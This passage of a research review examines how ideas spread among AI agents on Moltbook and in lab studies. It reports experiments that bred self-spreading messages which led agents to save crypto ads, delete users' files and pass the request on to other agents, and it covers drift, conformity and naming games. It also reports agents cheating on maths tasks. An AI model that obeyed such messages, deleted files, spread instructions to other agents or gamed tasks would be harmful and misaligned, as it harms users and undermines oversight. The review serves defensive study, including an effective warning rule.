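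The condition applies only while most agents are new to the idea. Once many have adopted it, some meetings are between two carriers and produce no new ones. The condition also assumes that p stays the same from hop to hop, which the chain was built to test.

### Did the chance of passing it on hold up?

For this test, the researchers mainly used messages that asked agents to take one of four actions, ranging from saving an advertisement for a crypto coin in a text file to deleting a user's files. For each action, they bred a message that survived five hops on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tried to breed a message that made agents leak secrets, but it never spread on Haiku.

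The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported the rates at each hop in *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒”* (2026). On average across the four messages, 62% to 81% of meetings produced a new carrier on Gemini 3 Flash, and 43% to 61% did on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even at 43%, the number of carriers would grow if each one met three agents new to the idea. The rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly level.

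The messages were that stable partly because the researchers kept only those that had already survived a five-hop test. The result proves that some messages can keep spreading under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how well a typical message would spread.

The next table shows why meetings failed. It separates the original carrier from later carriers and groups the later ones by where they had saved the message.

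| Carrier | Share of later carriers | Passed it on | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later, saved in personality file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later, saved in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers differed most in whether they tried to pass the idea on at all. Later carriers often failed to raise the subject, especially if they had saved the message outside the personality file. The software didn't load those other files automatically, and agents that did open them often ignored the parts about passing the idea on. When the carrier raised the subject, the other agent adopted the idea 62% of the time with the original carrier, 71% with a carrier of the second kind in the table, and 55% with one of the third.

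On Moltbook, an idea would first have to get from a post into an agent's lasting files. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that only browsed a forum saved nothing unless their owner asked them to.

### Some models refused to start

Resistance to these messages varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a message into its personality file, it refused to follow the message, deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so with an empty personality file. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had rejected the idea of AI dominance in the coding team.

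The researchers had bred most of the messages on Haiku, so another model may have resisted them only because they were adapted to Haiku. That is unlikely for Sonnet, because breeding messages specifically against it also failed, even when the requested action was harmless. Sonnet appeared to treat any instruction to pass the message on as a warning sign.

### Idle agents, busy agents and warned agents

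The researchers also varied the agents' circumstances and found that agents with an empty personality file and nothing to do were the most susceptible. A detailed personality didn't make agents immune. An agent playing a pirate adopted a message in character.

Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly by distracting those that had already adopted a message. When such an agent was next activated, it would find its unfinished project and fail to mention the message to anyone. Telling agents that they were on a social network for agents also reduced the spread substantially, because it made them trust what they read less.

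The most effective defense was a short warning in the default personality file. The researchers warned the agent that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told it to refuse any request that involved both doing something and passing the request on. The four action messages then stopped spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to remove the message from the carrier's own file.

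The researchers bred new messages for 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5 to see whether selection could get around the warning. None of the more than 150 messages they tried got past the first hop. A few agents agreed to carry out the action but refused to pass the request on.

The warning works so well because it describes the one feature that all of these messages needed, a request to spread them. Messages with a vague request died out as agents stopped mentioning them, while those with a clear request were easy to recognise. The researchers caution that more sophisticated methods might get round the warning. It would also not stop most memes, because they contain no such request.

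### The message changes while it travels

In a separate test of up to ten hops, the researchers used messages about beliefs and let the messages change as they spread. An agent counted as a carrier if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if that no longer resembled the original idea. To measure how much of the idea remained, they asked carriers questions related to it and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 2.

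For some messages, these scores fell from hop to hop, but the share of agents that became carriers did not. In one chain, early carriers urged other agents to take a position on the rights of AI systems. Late carriers no longer mentioned rights and kept only the custom of treating the next agent as a real mind and asking it to do the same for the one after. In a keyword search for "rights", the idea would have appeared to die out, even though a descendant of it was spreading as well as ever.

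Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite their personality file, so they blended the new idea with OpenClaw's default text about being helpful. They also retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to move it towards a version they found easier to accept.

Drift was smaller when agents copied a text word for word, as they mostly did with the action messages. The researchers ran each of the four messages for 20 hops, deleting everything except the personality file between meetings, and all four reached the end. The researchers measured change by calculating what share of each surviving text's six-word sequences also appeared in the original. Two of the messages stayed almost intact. The other two accumulated changes, and copies of the coin advertisement split into one group that stayed fairly close to the original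 and another that no longer resembled it.

These inherited changes are the kind of evidence for copying that is missing for most motifs on Moltbook.

Some of the changed versions also appeared to spread better than their ancestors when the researchers tested each in 50 new meetings, which would be natural selection. But with 50 meetings each, two versions with success rates near one half must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

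### Why the messages kept mentioning consciousness and resonance

The messages about beliefs came to share a vocabulary that had little to do with their subjects. Whether they were about whales or world politics, they tended to mention consciousness, memory, echoes, mirrors and resonance. They also described agents as "nodes" following "protocols". This language may help an idea spread, or language models may tend to write this way when asked for an idea that spreads.

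To find out, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write ten new messages for each idea, with no selection. They did this once with the original request and once with a reworded version that left out hints, such as the mention that agents' memories were wiped. They compared how often each theme appeared in the two sets.

| Theme | New, original request | New, reworded request | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
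| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Networks of nodes | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

If a theme helped messages spread, selection should have made it more common. Three themes became slightly more common and three became less common, with convergence dropping the most. Consciousness already appeared in 96% of the unselected messages, so it could hardly become more common. That figure fell to 53% when the request was reworded, which suggests that the researchers' original wording had prompted much of the talk about consciousness.

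The researchers also gave the reworded request to six models, including Kimi for a second time. Consciousness appeared in 27% to 55% of the messages from five of them, but in only 1% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the themes appeared before any selection, so they mainly reflect what models already tend to write about.

The themes could still have a smaller effect on spread. When the researchers had a model rewrite the messages without the themes, most versions of the harmful ideas spread less well. But the rewriting itself was partly responsible, since versions that kept two of the themes also did worse than the originals. Removing the themes made little consistent difference to the action messages. The researchers also bred some messages from scratch without the themes, and a few of these spread well.

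The researchers then tested the link inside two models. They compared the models' internal activity on messages with and without the themes, and used the difference to push the models towards the themes. The agents had an ordinary hobby, such as gardening, and the researchers asked them open questions like what they wanted to do. Up to a point, a stronger push made the agents choose to message another agent more often. On Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from near zero to about 80%, according to 量子位. But the messages with the themes may also have contained stronger appeals to spread. If so, the push would have made agents message others more for a reason unrelated to echoes and resonance.

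Agents also wrote about these subjects when nobody had planted them. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and let six agents running on Claude and Gemini models use it freely, and the agents wrote about consciousness, digital souls and continuity. Posts on these themes across many Moltbook accounts are therefore poor evidence of copying, because agents running on similar models could produce them without any contact with each other.

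### Why it was harder on a forum

The private copy also let the researchers test whether an idea could spread through posts. They placed a message in the newest post and gave a fresh agent access to the site. If the agent adopted the message, they wiped its context window, moved the site's clock forward two hours and waited for it to write its own post. They then used that post to test the next agent.

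None of the bred messages spread beyond the first agent. A few posts convinced an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, but what that agent wrote next was too diluted to convince another, because it mixed in subjects from the many other posts the agent had read. The result was the same with empty personality files and with a completely harmless message.

Passing an idea on was much easier in the chain, where agents mostly had nothing else to do and talked privately with one carrier for up to ten turns. An agent on Moltbook sees a post among many others and may never return to it.

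A post can make up for this by reaching more readers. If a new post on Moltbook reaches about 230 agents before it leaves the newest list, and each carrier writes one post, the number of carriers grows as long as p is above 1 in 230, or about 0.4%. That is far below the rates in the chain, and an experiment could easily miss it. At that rate, researchers would need about 690 trials of the same post to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The private forum results make rapid spread of these messages unlikely, but they can't rule out slow spread among thousands of readers.

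Ideas can also spread without a designed message. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread through the group, and other agents tried to stop it. Since the agents faced similar problems, some may have discovered the cheat independently.

In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker and colleagues biased one of six agents towards a concept by adding unrelated text to its prompt. The bias spread to the rest of the network through messages that didn't mention the concept, and it weakened along the way but didn't disappear. A warning about explicit requests would probably not protect against this kind of influence. Such a bias could also make agents favour the same word or topic without any of them recognisably copying a phrase.

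Moltbook also mixes base models, whereas the agents in the chain normally shared one, and this could make a large difference. The only message that made progress on the private forum was partly an ordinary computer virus, which used a program to rewrite the agent's files. It passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. If those rates depend only on the reading agent's model, each carrier in an all-Gemini population would need to reach two others for the number of carriers to grow. In an even mixture of the three models, the average rate would be about 22%, and each carrier would need to reach five.

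## How quickly did themes converge across agents built on different models?

Nobody has measured how long a theme took to cross from one model's agents to another's on Moltbook, because the site's public archive doesn't record which model wrote a post. That measurement would give researchers much better evidence of how themes spread there. In the laboratory, a message that passed easily between agents running on Gemini often stopped spreading when it reached agents running on Claude.

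### Which model wrote the post?

Yee and Koh (2026), who analysed the archive in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, call the missing labels a fundamental constraint on their work. Moltbook itself may not have the information. Li and colleagues explain that an agent's configuration files stay on the owner's machine, where the site can't read them.

Some agents name their model when they introduce themselves. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) could identify model families for only about 35% of their data. They labelled 1,014 agents as Claude and 35 as GPT, which is too few GPT agents for a useful comparison. If 1% of all agents used a motif, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 35 GPT agents did.

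The MoltNet dataset may be a better source. Its 149,574 agent profiles have a field for the agent's self-reported model, according to Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*. But Lu and colleagues don't compare Moltbook's agents by model or report how many profiles have that field filled in.

Even an accurate label for the model behind an account can go out of date. Astral Codex Ten describes an early post by an agent called Pith about being moved to a different model, Kimi, which it found "sharper, faster". An agent can keep its account and memory through such a change, so researchers would need to label the model behind each post rather than each account.

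They could also try to recognise models by their style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current models can often tell which of a few dozen models wrote a single text. For example, Gemini tends to give invented people the same common names, and Claude's stories tend to end by returning to their opening. But Claude Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 93%. Both attributed nearly all of the newer Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Either model could easily have mistaken Pith's posts for Claude's.

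Using style to infer which model an agent runs on is also circular. If a GPT agent picks up a phrase that Claude agents often use, a classifier that relies on such phrases may label the agent as Claude, and that case of spread between models disappears from the data. The classifier in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* doesn't help here, because it used style to identify individual Moltbook accounts, not the models behind them.

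Other agent networks run on a single known model. Every agent on the image-sharing network in *AI-Gram* (2026) runs on GPT-4o. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older network whose agents Lin and colleagues describe as driven by ChatGPT. Researchers can use data from these networks to measure how quickly copies of one model converge, but not whether a motif spreads from one model to another.

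### The first week, day by day

Even without labels, researchers can date when motifs appeared and when other accounts adopted them. The table combines Holtz's post counts, Lewis's reading of early posts, and other records of the first days.

| Date (2026) | Posts that day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 44 | Dominus writes "my human" in the site's seventh post |
| 29 January | about 400 | AI-Noon explains the isnād and comments on a post by eudaemon_0, which starts using its religious terms within hours |
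| 30 January | about 7,400 | Crustafarianism and the "Claw Republic" probably exist by this date |
| 2 February | not in Holtz's data | Moltbook reports more than 1.5 million sign-ups |
| 5 February | not in Holtz's data | A third agent applies the isnād to its own memory and credits eudaemon_0 |

The date for Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, is an estimate. Astral Codex Ten's first report describes agents forming religions and micronations within twelve hours, and several new submolts appearing each minute at 3:30 in the morning. That pace doesn't fit 29 January, when agents wrote only about 400 posts all day. The report more likely describes the early hours of 30 January, and its twelve hours probably start from the rush of newcomers rather than the launch. One owner later said their agent had started the religion's submolt "while I slept".

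The word "crustafarian" then spread to many submolts, but only a small share of agents used it. Lin and colleagues found that more than 521 agents in over 80 submolts used it during the site's first eight weeks. Those agents were about 0.3% of the 170,000 or so they count.

Agents didn't settle on one way of using the word "crustafarian". Lin and colleagues tracked which words appeared in similar contexts from week to week. Early on, the closest matches to "crustafarian" included "tenets" and "lorb", and later they included "scripture" and "taoism". On average, words shifted in use about twice as fast on Moltbook as on Reddit. Some of that may reflect Moltbook's rapid growth. Words shifted even faster in the first eight weeks of a subreddit about coding with AI, but Lin and colleagues set that result aside because the subreddit was growing so fast.

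The quickest well-documented transfer of a theme was between AI-Noon and eudaemon_0, but it may not have happened through the forum. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a second report written after the first weekend, describes eudaemon_0 mentioning ikhlas, an Islamic term for sincerity, almost everywhere. The best guess in the report is that the two agents had connected through Claude Connect, an app that kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, this case is weak evidence of how fast agents pick up themes from a feed.

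These dates are for the earliest recorded uses. Gautam and colleagues' program began collecting comments only on 2 February, so their archive is missing most of what spread through comments in the first days. People may also have started some of the motifs, as Li argues.

### How fast did the agents connect?

A theme can spread only among agents that can reach one another's posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) summarises a study by Nigel Williams and Nicole Ferdinand, which found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day. The study also found far fewer two-way links than on Reddit or Bluesky, which suggests that agents were mainly broadcasting.

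Nearly all the agents on a forum can easily end up connected. If 1,000 agents each comment once on the same popular post, a chain of links joins all of them, even though none has replied to any of the others. The definition of a link also affects how connected the agents appear. *Let There Be Claws* linked two agents if both had posted in the same submolt, and found about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or 62% of all possible pairs. Most of these links exist only because so many agents posted in m/general. When the study counted comments on posts instead, only about 1% of links ran both ways.

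Most accounts also had little time to pick up themes from the forum. In the first 12 days, the median time between an account's first and last recorded post or comment was 2.48 minutes. An account like that was probably active during a single visit, so it could have copied a phrase from the feed it had just loaded, but it couldn't have adopted one it had seen days earlier.

### Why speed alone proves little

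Suppose that a motif spreads only by copying and that the number of agents using it grows by half at each check-in. The time it takes to double is

> interval × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.71 × interval

| | Check-in every 30 minutes | Check-in every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 51 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| Time to grow from 1 agent to 1,000 | 8.5 hours | 2.8 days |

The four-hour column fits the first week better, because Moltbook didn't shorten the suggested wait to 30 minutes until 5 February. At the four-hour pace, the number of agents using the motif would grow about 11-fold in a day. But the number of posts on the whole site grew about 18-fold between 29 and 30 January. A phrase that nobody copied would have grown faster that day than one spreading by copying at this rate, as long as it kept the same share of posts.

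Independent invention doesn't need time to build up. If 10,000 agents all check in for the first time within four hours, and each has a 1% chance of making a certain joke, about 100 of them will make it in that time. A motif that appears in 100 unconnected accounts within four hours therefore suggests a common cause, but copying can be just as quick if one post is prominent enough. If the same 10,000 agents all load a post from the hot feed and 1% of them copy its joke, that also produces 100 jokes in four hours.

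Model labels would help, but the order in which models started using a motif could still mislead. Suppose each of the 1,014 Claude agents and 35 GPT agents that Lin and colleagues identified has a 1% chance per day of using a phrase, with no copying. About ten Claude agents would use it on the first day, while the first GPT agent would use it on the third or fourth day, on average. The phrase would seem to have spread from Claude to GPT, even though the groups differ only in size.

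### How fast groups of identical agents agree

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers know every agent's model and what it has seen. The best-known test is the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name for something without discussing it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents:

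1. The software picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a different random order.
2. Each agent chooses a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
3. Each agent sees what its partner chose and remembers its last five games.
4. The software picks another pair.

Groups of agents running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter by round 15, with rounds counted across the whole group. They did this even though the agents didn't know they belonged to a group and nothing rewarded group-wide agreement. Groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

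The letter that prevailed depended on the model. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, each group settled on A, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. When the choice was among ten other letters, individual Claude agents showed no detectable preference at first, yet their groups settled on some letters more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters. Agents almost always repeated a successful choice and switched after a failure, but by their third game they responded to the two letters differently, and the group amplified the difference.

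Agreement can be faster still if a prompt suggests the answer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models in a similar game. Six reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the researchers' rule could detect one. Detailed records survive for five of these six groups, and in all five, the first 20 interactions were all matches because the agents had picked the first name on the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the five groups needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention.

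In this experiment, the agents agreed before they could have influenced one another, because they had the same list and the same habit. All five models had that habit, so a group that mixed them would presumably have agreed just as quickly.

Other set-ups converge more slowly. In the standard mathematical version of the game, the interactions needed grow with the number of players N as N³ᐟ², according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). A group 100 times as large would need 1,000 times as many interactions, or ten times as many per agent. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 agents could each play with only three fixed neighbours. The groups narrowed their choices to three or fewer within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single convention within the 1,600-round limit.

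Some groups may never agree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated larger groups using an earlier study's records of how four models choose between two words in every possible situation. For some pairs of words, the group still hadn't agreed after 100,000 rounds.

These games also make agreement easier than a forum does. Players know that matching is the goal, and they learn immediately whether they succeeded. An agent on Moltbook gets no points for using the same phrase as its neighbours.

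### Would a mixture of models agree?

Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups to future work, and the other naming games also seem to have used one model at a time. A study of opinions offers a way to estimate what a mixture might do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two options, such as cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw what all the others had chosen and made its own choice again. They tested nine models on 100 such pairs, and one formula fitted almost all of the results:

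> chance of choosing the first option = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the group's current lean, which runs from −1 if everyone supports the second option to 1 if everyone supports the first. β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own preference. For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first option 69% of the time. If 90% of the others support the second option, it chooses the first only 8% of the time.

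A group can therefore get stuck on an option that its agents don't prefer if enough of them start with it. De Marzo and colleagues found that this could happen for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

The same formula gives a rough prediction for a mixture of models. Suppose half the agents run on a model that slightly prefers the first option (h = 0.2), half run on one that slightly prefers the second (h = −0.2), and every agent sees every other agent's choice.

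| Strength of conformity (β) | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The group stays split, with about 60% of each model's agents choosing their own favourite |
| 2 | About 97% of agents end up on one option, and either option can prevail |

With strong conformity, about 95% of the agents whose model preferred the losing option would adopt the winning one. A mixed group can therefore converge despite different preferences, but not if conformity is weak. The calculation assumes that both models conform equally and that agents respond to agents built on the other model as they do to those built on their own. Laustsen and colleagues' tests on pairs of agents suggest that the second assumption is often wrong.

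Rival models may also start out closer than the example assumes. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across the 100 topics, and that models from the same family agreed most. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents coordinated better without communicating when their models came from the same family. A mixed group would probably agree quickly where its models share a favourite and more slowly, or not at all, where they don't.

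Models also differ in how readily they accept a new custom. Lu and colleagues tested 22 models on a small forum where agents discussed whether technical posts should always state a confidence level and use numbered points, the kind of format that could spread on Moltbook. After eight rounds under the same conditions, almost all the agents on GPT-5.4 supported the rule, but almost none on GLM-5 did. The study measured agents' stated support on a scale from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show whether they went on to use the format. But on a mixed forum, a format could plausibly reach nearly all the agents on one model without spreading to those on other models.

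Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups of agents that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used a different one. In one case, the added agents overturned the convention when they made up only 2% of the group, while in another it took 67%. On a mixed forum, agents whose model strongly favours one phrase could similarly set the convention for the rest without anyone planning it.

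*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) is a rare study that mixed models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 played a coordination game together in groups of 2 to 17. The study ran only one to three sessions for each combination, and the task didn't involve picking up a phrase or a topic, so it can't show how fast a motif would spread between models.

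### The best available estimate

On Moltbook, well-known motifs appeared within about two days of the launch, and at least one set of terms passed between agents with different owners within hours. These times are for spread across accounts, and nobody knows how many of the accounts ran on different models. There may have been little variety at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the early agents were "the same AI", meaning Claude, and the few labels that Lin and colleagues recovered also suggest this.

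Agents built on different models probably converge by their first check-in on motifs that several models already favour or that a shared instruction suggests. The clearest example is the agents that all picked the first name on a list.

When agents have to learn an arbitrary phrase from one another, the speed of convergence has been measured only in groups running on a single model. If one check-in counted as one round of the naming game, 15 rounds would take 7.5 hours at 30-minute intervals and two and a half days at four-hour intervals. A real forum would probably be slower, because its agents have no reward for matching and see only a small part of what others write. A group with a mixture of models could converge about as fast as a single-model group or stay divided indefinitely, and we can't tell from the existing experiments which is more likely.
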